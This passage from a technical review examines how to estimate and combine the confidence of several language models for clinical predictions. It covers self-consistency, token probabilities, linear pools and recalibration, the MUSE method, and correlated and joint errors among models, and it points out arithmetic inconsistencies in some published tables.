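The tokens' log-probability, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain, did about as well as the explanations and counter-evidence combined. The counter-evidence test takes a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of 72 seconds for the original answers. But over all MedQA questions, including those on which the answers disagreed, log-probability had an AUROC of 0.400. Higher values there tended to accompany errors, so a hospital would have to check whether high values indicate correct or incorrect answers before using log-probability.

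ProbeGuard then uses labelled questions to choose a cut-off with a statistical bound on the error rate. With the limit set at 15%, it answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. More labelled questions from the same exam raised the share answered to 89%. The 15% limit is easy to meet, because only 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong to begin with, so a system that answered all of the questions would also have stayed under it. At a stricter limit of 10%, ProbeGuard could not answer any questions until it had the extra labelled questions. It then answered 22%, with an error rate of 6.5%.

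The flip rates differed in the same direction for two other models, although Llama-3.1-8B also changed up to 28.3% of its correct answers. All three models have about 8 billion parameters, and all the questions were multiple-choice. It is unknown whether counter-evidence works as well for a free-text question about a real patient.

### Signals inside the model

Repeated sampling discards much of the information in a model's token probabilities. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer token a probability of 96%. The entropy is 0.24 bits if the remaining 4% all belongs to one other token, and 0.46 bits if it is spread evenly over 40 tokens. In both cases, ten samples would be identical about two-thirds of the time, so counting them would rarely reveal the difference.

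*The Alignment Paradox* tested whether final-layer entropy, the entropy of a model's output probabilities, can detect confident errors. The test used 500 right and 500 wrong answers each from Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, all given to factual questions with a probability of at least 95%. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen. Self-consistency over ten runs had AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516, close to chance.

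Restricting the test to high-probability answers removes most of the variation that self-consistency measures, which partly explains why self-consistency did poorly. Still, the argument is about these answers, and a single model's own output contained a usable warning. The average probability of the answer's tokens worked almost as well (0.661) as the entropy (0.723).

Many errors remain after filtering with these signals. Skipping the 20% of high-probability answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy on the rest from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen.

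Classifiers trained on a model's internal representations can do better than the model's own estimate. *The Alignment Paradox* reports that, using 4,000 labelled answers, such classifiers separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.82 in the middle and late layers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports 0.986 for a classifier of this kind on one model, compared with 0.908 for the best measure based on the model's visible behaviour.

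A clinician needs to know whether an error will make the final answer wrong, and a classifier that detects errors well may not predict this. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), classifiers had an AUROC above 0.98 for detecting errors that the researchers had inserted into a model's working, but were at or near chance in predicting whether those errors would make the final answer wrong.

The meaning of an internal signal can also change with the model's settings. In Althoubi's experiment with Qwen3-8B, answers with a higher log-probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was switched off, but less likely to be correct when it was switched on. All of these methods also require token probabilities or model weights, which hospitals often cannot get for commercial models.

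### What labelled cases can correct

A hospital with labelled cases can correct the overconfidence of self-agreement without another model. If unanimous answers are right on 87% of those cases, it can report 87% confidence instead of 100%.

The corrected figure is accurate on average but the same for every unanimous answer, so it does not show which 13% of those answers are wrong. For GPT-4.1 on Ding's science questions, the corrected confidence in a high-agreement answer would be 52%, which is calibrated but gives the user little reason to rely on the answer.

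A confidence score fitted on one model can also be poorly calibrated on another. Althoubi fitted a score that combined several signals on Google's Gemma 3 models and applied it to Olmo 3, an open model from another developer. The expected calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo 3.

### Which claim survives

Gorbett and Jana write that a model can make confident errors and that uncertainty signals from within the model are "blind to this case by construction". This is true of self-agreement when the model gives the same answer every time. It does not hold for all single-model methods, because token probabilities, internal representations and retrieved evidence each separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones better than chance.

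The case for using several models rests mainly on comparisons with weak alternatives. For Mistral-7B, Hamidieh and colleagues' total uncertainty measure had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best single-model measure they tested. None of the single-model measures used labelled data, so the comparison left out trained classifiers and local recalibration, the two methods most likely to make a single model sufficient.

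The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that consistent answers from one model are not enough to show that the answer is right. Whether a hospital also needs other models depends on how much they improve on a single model already corrected using that hospital's patient outcomes. The experiments on exam and trivia questions did not measure that improvement.

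## Combining the estimates of several models

The simplest way to combine several models is to average their probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool. If three models estimate a patient's risk of sepsis at 90%, 80% and 20%, the average is 63%. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces this method to at least 1961, as a way to combine the opinions of human experts.

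Majority voting is cruder because it discards how sure each model was. Each model answers "yes" or "no", and the share of "yes" votes serves as the probability, here 67%. If all three models put the risk at 30%, all three vote "no" and the share is 0%. Three models can also produce only four shares (0%, 33%, 67% and 100%), so their vote can never estimate a patient's risk at 10%. Crowdsourcing researchers have more elaborate rules for merging the answers of human annotators, and *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) applies them to eleven language models to test the calibration of the result.

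### Why averaging calibrated estimates makes them too cautious

Suppose half the patients on a ward have sepsis, and two calibrated models each give a patient an 80% risk. The average is 80%. If both models relied on the same evidence, 80% is right, because the second model added nothing. But one model may have relied on the blood results and the other on the nurse's notes. If these two sources are independent among patients with sepsis, and also among patients without it, Bayes' theorem gives

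combined odds = O₁ × O₂ / O₀,

where O₁ and O₂ are the odds from the two models and O₀ is the odds at the event rate. Here that is 4 × 4 / 1 = 16, or a risk of 94%. The gap can be wider for rarer outcomes. At an event rate of 10%, two models that each state 30% on independent evidence imply a risk of 62%.

The next table extends the first example to the whole ward. Each model gives half the patients a probability of 80% and the other half 20%, and both models are perfectly calibrated.

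| Estimate | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model alone | 0 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| Average of the two | 0.096 | 0.90 | 0.131 |
| Average, then recalibrated | 0 | 0.90 | 0.118 |

Averaging the models' estimates worsens calibration, but the average ranks patients better and has the lower Brier score. A developer who looked only at expected calibration error (ECE) would reject the average, even though its predictions are better.

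Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if more than one forecast has positive weight. To prove this for two models with equal weights, let p₁ and p₂ be the calibrated risks, p̄ their average and y the outcome. Because each model is calibrated, E[y p̄] = (E[p₁²] + E[p₂²]) / 2. If p̄ were calibrated too, this would equal E[p̄²]. Instead, it exceeds E[p̄²] by E[(p₁ − p₂)²] / 4, which is positive unless the models always agree. The averages therefore lie too close to the event rate.

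The Brier score of the average does come with a guarantee:

Brier(average) = average Brier score of the models − average variance of their estimates.

The variance is never negative, so the average can't do worse than the typical member. It can still do worse than the best one.

### Correcting the pooled estimate

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, note that ideally one would combine the information behind the forecasts, which is rarely possible with human experts. A hospital can, however, give every language model the whole patient record. The models then share most of their evidence and differ mainly in how they interpret it, so the right answer in the example is probably between 80% and 94%.

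Patients with known outcomes can show where. A hospital can fit

log odds of the outcome = a + b(L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the log odds of the two models' risks. With an event rate of 50% and calibrated models, b = 0.5 fits two models that share all their evidence and gives 80%. With independent evidence, b = 1 fits and gives 94%. This is Platt scaling applied to the pool, and it has only two parameters.

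Ranjan and Gneiting propose another correction, the beta-transformed linear pool. It passes the weighted average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. The analyst fits the distribution's two parameters to known outcomes. If both parameters are 1, the average does not change. If both are 3, an average of 80% becomes 94% and an average of 50% stays at 50%.

Most language models are overconfident, so the caution that averaging adds can be an advantage. If one model gives a patient a 95% probability of an outcome and another gives 5%, at least one of them is badly wrong, and averaging to 50% limits the error. Gneiting and Ranjan attribute the practical success of linear pools to their tendency to spread forecasts out, which helps when the individual forecasts are too narrow. Whether a plain average needs sharpening or softening therefore depends on how overconfident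 the models are and how much evidence they share, and it is hard to tell without local data.

*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes a different remedy for a pool that is too cautious, which is to drop the lowest and highest forecasts before averaging. For estimates of 90%, 80% and 20%, dropping one from each end leaves 80%. The rule drops these forecasts regardless of how confident the models behind them were.

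### Splitting uncertainty into doubt and disagreement

An average of 63% can come from three models that all state about 63%, or from models that contradict each other. Entropy, written H(p) for a risk p, separates these cases. The entropy of the average risk p̄ splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(p_i) + Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The first part is the doubt within each model. The second is the disagreement between models, which is zero when all the estimates are the same. (The between-model measure for free text in the previous section rests on the same idea, with similarity of meaning in place of entropy.)

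If three models estimate probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of their average, is about 0.95 bits. The entropies of the individual estimates are 0.47, 0.72 and 0.72, which average 0.64, so disagreement between the models accounts for the other 0.31 bits.

Dropping the dissenting third model reduces disagreement to 0.014 bits and raises the average risk from 63% to 85%. The remaining models nearly agree, but no one has learned anything new about the patient. If the patient does not have sepsis, removing the third model raises the squared error from 0.40 to 0.72. Removing it lowers the expected squared error only if the true risk is above 74%, the midpoint between the two averages. A hospital should not read low disagreement as confidence when it results from removing a dissenting model.

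The minority in a vote is sometimes right. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes panels in which a language model plays several medical specialists who vote on each diagnosis. In its case studies, most specialists rejected a correct diagnosis, and another agent, acting as attending physician, recovered it by weighing the minority's reasons. Case studies can't establish how often this happens, but a rule that discards minority votes would have missed these diagnoses.

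### How MUSE selects estimates

MUSE (Multi-LLM Uncertainty via Subset Ensembles) is a method that selects which estimates to average for each patient. Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, base it on the idea that agreement between models marks reliable predictions. It works as follows:

1. Each model answers the yes-or-no question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The share of "yes" answers is its estimate.
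2. Software draws nine of the ten answers with replacement and recomputes the share, 100 times over. This is a bootstrap, and it shows how much the estimate depends on which answers the model happened to give.
3. The estimates are ranked by confidence, |p − 0.5|, and the most confident one starts the subset.
4. The software adds the next most confident estimate and measures the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between each member and the subset's mean.
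5. Once the subset has reached a minimum size, the greedy version stops when a new member would raise this disagreement by more than a set tolerance. The conservative version adds disagreement to a weighted average of the members' entropies, and stops unless the new member lowers the total by enough.
6. The final risk is the mean of the subset. A weighted variant gives each estimate a weight of 1 − H(p), so confident estimates count for more.

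Step 4 measures disagreement a little differently from the formula above, because it compares each member separately with the mean. For estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the disagreement is about 0.08 bits, and without the 0.2 it is about 0.004. Kruse and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.04, so with a minimum size of two, greedy MUSE would leave out the 0.2.

The minimum size was 20, but the experiments used only four models, which makes sense only if the pool contains many bootstrap values from each model. A model that answers "no" ten times out of ten has 100 bootstrap values of exactly 0%, all with the highest possible confidence, and these can fill the first 20 places. MUSE therefore starts with the model that gives the most consistent answers, but consistency is weak evidence that they are correct. After that, one dissenting value among 20 or more rarely moves the average disagreement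 by 0.04. The published inclusion rates fit this reading: for predicting stays of three days or more, they total 91% for greedy selection and 32% for conservative selection.

### How well MUSE predicted hospital outcomes

The four models were Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2-7B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, all small by current standards. The main clinical data were intensive care records from a Boston hospital, extracted with the *MIMIC-Extract* pipeline (Wang, McDermott and colleagues, 2019). The next table compares greedy MUSE with the plain mean of all the models and with the single model with the best AUROC from repeated answers.

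| Outcome | Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of 3 days or more | DeepSeek alone | 0.578 | 0.139 | 0.319 |
| | Plain mean | 0.539 | 0.070 | 0.410 |
| | Greedy MUSE | 0.615 | 0.124 | 0.275 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | DeepSeek alone | 0.591 | 0.302 | 0.268 |
| | Plain mean | 0.584 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| | Greedy MUSE | 0.605 | 0.350 | 0.260 |
| Death in hospital | Qwen2 alone | 0.593 | 0.033 | 0.102 |
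| | Plain mean | 0.595 | 0.023 | 0.102 |
| | Greedy MUSE | 0.596 | 0.024 | 0.105 |

As reported, MUSE ranked patients better than the plain mean but was worse calibrated, and for stays of seven days or more its ECE was ten times as high. However, two of the rows for the plain mean are arithmetically impossible if they describe the average of the four models' estimates.

For stays of three days or more, the four models had an average Brier score of 0.343. Averaging their predictions can't give a higher score than this, yet the table lists 0.410. For stays of seven days or more, the models' average score was 0.361. Averaging the predictions can lower this by at most 0.25, the maximum variance of probabilities between 0 and 1, so the result must be at least 0.111, yet the table lists 0.078. The comparison between MUSE and plain averaging is therefore unreliable for both lengths of stay.

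MUSE's scores are poor even in absolute terms. For stays of three days or more, predicting a 50% risk for every patient would have given a Brier score of 0.250, better than MUSE's 0.275. For stays of seven days or more, its ECE of 0.350 means that its predicted risks differed from the observed rates by 35 percentage points on average.

How the cohort was built may explain part of that error. MIMIC-Extract includes only intensive care stays of less than ten days, so "seven days or more" means seven to ten, and a language model has no information that longer stays were excluded. MIMIC-Extract's length-of-stay variable also measures time in intensive care, whereas Kruse and colleagues describe the task as predicting time in hospital. If the prompts asked about the hospital stay, a correct prediction of a long stay would be scored as an error for a patient who spent two days in intensive care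 and a week on a ward.

The figures for death in hospital are consistent with each other, and they show MUSE and the plain mean performing almost equally well. Kruse and colleagues do not give the death rate, which is needed to interpret the Brier score. Greedy MUSE's score of 0.105 is better than predicting the death rate for every patient only if more than 11.9% of them died. A second version, run on all four models, scored 0.096 with an AUROC of 0.623, which is better only if more than 10.7% died. If 10% died, predicting 10% for every patient would score 0.090, better than both versions.

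Qwen2 alone ranked patients by risk of death better than any version of MUSE. Its whole-answer likelihoods reached an AUROC of 0.680, but their ECE was 0.477. Platt scaling on data from local patients could have removed most of that calibration error without changing the AUROC, but Kruse and colleagues did not test recalibrated models.

### MUSE on other questions

Results were similar on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The best version of MUSE had an AUROC of 0.723 and an ECE of 0.382. The DeepSeek model's likelihoods had an AUROC of 0.729 but a much worse ECE of 0.573, and Kruse and colleagues present MUSE as the better balance of the two measures. Yet when the same DeepSeek model was asked each question ten times, its ECE was 0.188, about half that of MUSE, although its AUROC was lower at 0.631.

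The best version of MUSE also used just two models, DeepSeek and Qwen2. Which models were in the pool mattered much more than how MUSE selected among them. With all four in the pool, the greedy version, which starts with the most confident estimates, had an AUROC of 0.576. It did not exclude Mistral, whose repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.295 on this test, far worse than guessing. Removing Mistral by hand raised the AUROC to 0.695.

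Three diagnoses came from EHRShot, a set of Stanford health records. For heart attack, a combination of three models had the lowest Brier score, 0.244, which is hardly better than the 0.250 from giving every patient a 50% probability. For lupus, greedy MUSE had a Brier score of 0.225, much worse than the 0.068 of the DeepSeek model alone. For high blood lipids, all four models had an AUROC near or below 0.5, and greedy MUSE had a lower AUROC than any of them, 0.332.

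Kruse and colleagues also report that MUSE beat "naive" combinations on the heart attack task. For Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek, for example, MUSE had an AUROC of 0.658 and the naive combination had 0.574. The naive figure is the average of the three models' separate AUROCs (0.601, 0.502 and 0.620), so it measures how well a model picked at random would do on average. Averaging the three models' predictions could have given a higher or lower AUROC.

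### Training one model on the pool's estimates

Running four models for every patient takes a lot of computation, so Kruse and colleagues tried to transfer the pool's estimates to a single model. They fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen2 to predict stays of three days or more. The training text included either MUSE's probability or the separate models' probabilities. The next table gives the results for repeated answers.

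| Model | Training | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 0.513 | 0.156 | 0.284 |
| | With MUSE's probability | 0.493 | 0.200 | 0.294 |
| | With the models' probabilities | 0.478 | 0.166 | 0.292 |
| Qwen2 | None | 0.568 | 0.311 | 0.342 |
| | With MUSE's probability | 0.443 | 0.207 | 0.500 |
| | With the models' probabilities | 0.519 | 0.153 | 0.415 |

Kruse and colleagues call the results mixed, which is too favorable a description of Mistral's. Training made Mistral's calibration slightly worse, raising its ECE from 0.156 to 0.166. They describe the ECE as falling from 0.284, but that was the untrained model's Brier score. Qwen2's ECE fell by a third to a half, but its Brier score rose and it ranked patients less well.

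The probabilities may still have had some effect. Fine-tuning Mistral without them gave an ECE of about 0.30, so fine-tuning harmed its calibration less when they were included. For Qwen2, fine-tuning without them worked about as well or better.

In a further experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote explanations for the training cases, and the results varied widely. Mistral's likelihoods had the highest AUROC, 0.645, with explanations that left out MUSE's probability, and that model had an ECE of 0.528.

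### Ensembles on Stanford health records

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Clinical Outcome Predictions with (Large) Language Models*, tested ensembles on ten tasks from the same Stanford data, including predicting long stays, abnormal blood tests and new diagnoses. In their first experiment, they took a model that other researchers had trained on the coded records of 2.57 million patients, and trained small classifiers for each task on its internal representations. The ensemble averaged five such classifiers, which differed only in their random starting values and training settings.

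The average had a lower Brier score and a lower ECE than a single classifier on all ten tasks. On eight of them, the Brier score fell by 6% to 27%, as one would expect from averaging overconfident classifiers. The gains on the other two, low platelets and high potassium, are little evidence that ensembling helps, because the single classifier had apparently learned nothing. Its log loss on both was 0.694, almost exactly the 0.693 that results from predicting 50% for every patient.

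The averaged predictions for stays over seven days may have been worse than predicting the same probability for every patient. Chen and colleagues' Brier scores add up the errors for both outcomes, so they are twice as high as those in the rest of this section. On the usual scale, the score for this task fell from 0.282 to 0.247. The Shah Lab, which publishes the data, reports that 25.3% of the task's labels are positive. If the test patients had a similar rate, predicting that rate for every patient would have given a better score of 0.189.

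The second experiment pooled answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Each model answered every question five times, and Chen and colleagues used the entropy of the answers to predict whether the model was correct. Over the ten tasks, the AUROC of this signal averaged about 0.49 for each model alone, no better than guessing, and 0.65 for the pooled answers. Pooling gave a higher AUROC than either model alone on nine of the ten tasks.

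This is direct evidence from health records that disagreement between models can reveal errors that repeatedly asking one model does not. However, the pooled set contained ten answers and each model's own set contained only five, so part of the gain could come from the extra answers. Each task also had only 100 records, and in some tasks as few as 12 patients had the outcome.

Pooling did not improve the predictions. The pooled predictions had an average AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.51 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.47 for GPT-4. GPT-4's AUROC for anaemia was 0.20, so far below chance that the question and the label may have had opposite meanings. A warning signal is of limited use when the predictions are no better than guesses. Both models are now old, however, so these results may not apply to newer ones.

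### Choosing the members of an ensemble

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that combining the most accurate models is optimal if their errors are independent. In practice the errors are correlated, so the second most accurate model may add less than a weaker one from another developer.

Their method, greedy mutual information, starts with the model whose answers carry the most information about the correct one. At each step it adds the model with the largest

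I(Y; X_j | X_S),

where Y is the correct answer, X_j is the candidate's answer and X_S stands for the answers of the models already chosen. This is the information that the candidate adds to what the others already provide. To combine the answers, the software looks up every pattern, such as yes-yes-no, in a set of labelled questions and picks the answer that was correct most often.

Turkmen and colleagues tested the greedy method on 8,366 true-or-false statements made from Indian medical entrance questions, using twelve models that included GPT-5-chat, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The five models it selected had a combined error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. OpenAI models took the first four places in the accuracy ranking. The greedy method selected two OpenAI models, then added Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

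Choosing models for variety alone did not work, because good members must also be accurate. Another rule, which penalised any overlap with the models already chosen, picked Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4.1 nano early on. Both were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the error rate stayed around 17.3%.

Combining models gave only a small gain over a single model. In the run that Turkmen and colleagues describe in detail, GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% of the statements. Combining five well-chosen models led to about six fewer errors per 1,000 statements, and combining the five most accurate models led to no reduction. Adding more models also helps only up to a limit, because models share errors. By Turkmen and colleagues' formula, about 13% of answers stay wrong however many models vote, if every model is right 80% of the time and the correlation between errors is 0.55, the average they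 measured.

Adding models can increase the error rate. On general exam questions, the error rate fell to 14.1% with six models but rose to 17.1% with all thirteen, which was worse than the 15.0% of the best single model. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, and there were only 8,000 labelled statements to learn them from. A hospital with 500 labelled patients would have this problem with about five or six models. A formula with a few parameters, such as the logistic regression above, needs far fewer cases.

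An ensemble can combine language models with other kinds of models. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) pairs a language model with XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model, on tables of clinical data. It trains a calibrator to estimate the chance that the language model is right, using both models' confidence and how far they rely on the same measurements. But XGBoost alone was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 49% for the language model without examples and 75.3% when it was given examples and a list of the measurements that most influenced XGBoost's predictions. If the conventional model is better, a hospital should first check whether adding the language model improves its predictions.

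### A procedure for a hospital

None of these studies compared a pool with a single model that had been recalibrated on the same patients. A hospital can make that comparison itself with patients whose outcomes are known:

1. **Collect estimates.** Ask every candidate model for each patient's risk as a number, and average a few runs. Shares of "yes" answers are a poor input, because a share of 0% or 100% has infinite log odds.
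2. **Set the benchmark.** Divide the patients into a fitting group and a test group. Using only the fitting group, recalibrate each model and pick the one with the best Brier score. Include a conventional risk model if the hospital has one.
3. **Pool, then recalibrate.** Average the models' log odds and fit an intercept and slope to the result.
4. **Compare on the test group.** Calculate the difference in Brier score between the pool and the benchmark, with a confidence interval. Include the plain mean of the probabilities, also recalibrated, as a check on any more complicated method.
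5. **Count the cost** of the calls, the delay and the upkeep.

The correction after pooling is essential, because even perfectly calibrated models produce an uncalibrated average. Correcting each model before pooling is optional. If one model's risk estimates are always too high, the final intercept corrects the error. If one model's estimates are much more extreme than the others', they will dominate the average, so it helps to correct each model's slope first. Each extra parameter requires more labelled patients to estimate. Ebrahim's simulations support using about 500 patients for a single correction, and with that many, a sensible limit is one intercept and one slope for the whole pool.

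For a fair test, the best single model should also get as many calls per patient as the pool. If the pool has four models that each answer ten times, the single model should answer 40 times. Otherwise the pool may do better only because it averages out more random variation.

In Turkmen and colleagues' medical test, four extra calls per statement avoided about six errors per 1,000 statements, or one error for every 670 extra calls. The extra calls may be worthwhile for a decision about surgery but wasteful for a routine screen of every patient on a ward. The pool also changes whenever a vendor updates any model in it, so a hospital that combines four models has to refit and retest its correction more often than one that uses a single model.

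## Checking whether the models make the same mistakes

Combining models helps only if they tend to be wrong about different patients. Suppose five models each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient will need dialysis, and each is right for 80% of patients. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong for 5.8% of patients. All five are right for 32.8% (0.8⁵) and all five are wrong for 0.03% (0.2⁵). About 0.1% of unanimous answers are therefore wrong.

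Now suppose that all five models fail together on 10% of patients, perhaps because the record lacks the decisive finding, and that each errs independently on one in nine of the rest. Each model's overall error rate is still 20%.

| | Independent errors | Joint failure on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Each model wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Majority wrong | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Vote unanimous | 33% | 60% |
| Wrong among unanimous votes | 0.1% | 17% |
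| Majority wrong among split votes | 8.6% | 2.6% |

Testing each model separately would not reveal the difference between the two columns. Counting unanimous votes would be misleading, because the models agree more often in the column where their agreement is less reliable.

### How much real models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

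More accurate models shared more of their errors. According to the study's regression for Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rises to about 74%. Sharing a developer adds only two percentage points. Buying the two best models from two companies is therefore weak protection against shared errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

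Some of this overlap may come from faulty answer keys, which would mark models wrong for giving the same correct answer. The measure is also uninformative for yes-or-no predictions, because two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The relevant measure for those predictions is how often both models are wrong on the same case.

In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven systems each assessed 32 deliberately difficult cases from real patients, and all seven failed on 11 of them. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. Six of the seven chose the same operation for a patient who needed no surgery. Cases this difficult overstate how often models fail together in routine care, but doctors are most likely to want a second opinion on them. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) also found that many high-risk errors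 of three-model ensembles were unanimous.

Researchers often summarise such overlap as an effective number of independent votes. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between nine models was 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

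Finance provides a more extreme example. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily recommendations on large US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. The majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as the average model (60.1%). Independent voters would be expected to reach 64.9%. The three models nearly always said "buy", so they were right together when a stock rose and wrong together when it fell. The result is based on only 177 occasions in one year.

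### Why pairwise correlation cannot reveal joint failures

The effective number of votes depends only on comparisons between pairs of models, which are not enough to determine how often a whole pool fails. Two pools of three models, each tested on 100 yes-or-no cases, illustrate this.

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 60 | 70 |
| Exactly one wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 30 |
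| All three wrong | 10 | 0 |

In both pools, every model is wrong on 20 cases and every pair is wrong together on 10. All the correlations are therefore 0.375, and both pools are worth 1.7 votes. Yet 10 of the 70 unanimous answers are wrong in pool A and none in pool B, while the majority is wrong on 10 cases in pool A and 30 in pool B. The correlations therefore can't help a hospital choose between the pools. It should prefer pool B if it acts only on unanimous answers and pool A if it follows the majority.

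Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this for any pool of three or more models and recommends measuring the joint-failure rate β directly. This is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A rule that picks one of the models' answers, such as a majority vote, can be right at most 1 − β of the time. Its largest possible gain over the best single model is that model's error rate minus β. (A recalibrated average of probabilities can escape this limit, because the correction can raise a patient's risk above 50% even if every model put it below.)

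Chen tested pools drawn from 67 models by 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Questions | Every model wrong | 95% interval | Best single model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open answer | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 3.0% to 8.1% | 84% |
| Programming | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 2.6% to 17.6% | 83% |
| Science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% to 3% | 85% |
| Science, open answer | 10 of 79 (12.7%) | 6.2% to 22.0% | 77% |

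For mathematics, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise error correlations predicted that all the language models would fail on the same 2.1% of questions. The observed rate was about two and a half times as high. The prediction was accurate for pairs of language models but became less accurate as the pool grew.

The science results show how much the answer format matters. The 79 open-answer questions were multiple-choice questions with the options removed. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, they would all miss a question only about once in three million times, so a large pool can have a joint-failure rate of zero because some weak model guesses correctly. A free-text diagnosis is closer to the open-answer test. However, five language models graded the open answers, and any errors they shared could have changed the count.

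Users also may not be able to benefit from the fact that the models rarely all get the same question wrong. At least one model was right on every multiple-choice science question, but a user would have to know which one. On an easier mix of questions, Chen trained software to pick a model for each question. The models it picked were right 90.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the best single model.

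### When a vote loses to the best model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. Only five questions (1.6%) were missed by all 15 models, so a minority of models had the right answer on most of the questions the vote got wrong. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

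Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's weakness to these shared errors. The models' unequal accuracy probably contributed too, because every vote counted equally, including those of models that were right less than 60% of the time. The vote was ten percentage points more accurate than the models' average of 0.746 and beat 11 of the 15 models, but it lost to the four strongest.

All the models got the same five questions wrong, but not always because they shared a misconception. One question was about a resolution whose text was missing from the prompt, and others were ambiguous or legally contested. Hospital records have similar gaps, such as a missing blood result, and adding another model does not fill them.

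Chen's results also suggest that combining models works less well when some are much more accurate than others. Across 455 combinations of three models, the majority vote on hard questions was on average ten points less accurate than the best model in the combination. When the models were about equally accurate, combining answers from three different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than combining three answers from the best one.

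A formula explains why choosing different models is not enough. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose a hospital wants to pair a second model with one that is wrong 5% of the time. If the second model is wrong 20% of the time and its errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the first model's, both would be wrong on 2.7% of cases. If the second model is wrong only 5% of the time, both would be wrong on about 2.2% of cases, even with a correlation of 0.4.

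Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied this formula to 15 open models. They read the models' judgements of true and false claims from their internal representations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

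### Giving every model the same evidence

Models can also make the same errors because they read the same material. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 169 radiology questions. Each model answered each question twice, once from the question alone and once with a report that software had compiled from a radiology knowledge base. All models received the same report, which did not include other models' answers.

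With the report, the average share of models that answered a question correctly rose from 74% to 81%, and the median share that chose the most common answer rose from 85% to 97%. However, the most common answer was right on 149 questions with the report and 153 without it. That difference could be chance, but the stronger agreement did not make the most common answer more accurate. The number of questions on which at least 80% of models agreed but fewer than 40% were right rose from one to three.

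Disagreement remained a useful warning of a wrong answer. Without the report, median agreement was 88% when the most common answer was right and 56% when it was wrong. With the report, the medians were 97% and 59%. The exact figures for wrong answers are doubtful because they rest on only 16 and 20 questions, and because one subset has a published median of 15%, which is possible only with at least seven answer options.

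### Letting the models consult each other

Some systems go further and have models discuss a case, as specialists do at a tumour board. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, measured how one round of discussion affects what agreement is worth. The system makes nine calls to a language model for each question:

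1. One call names three relevant medical specialties.
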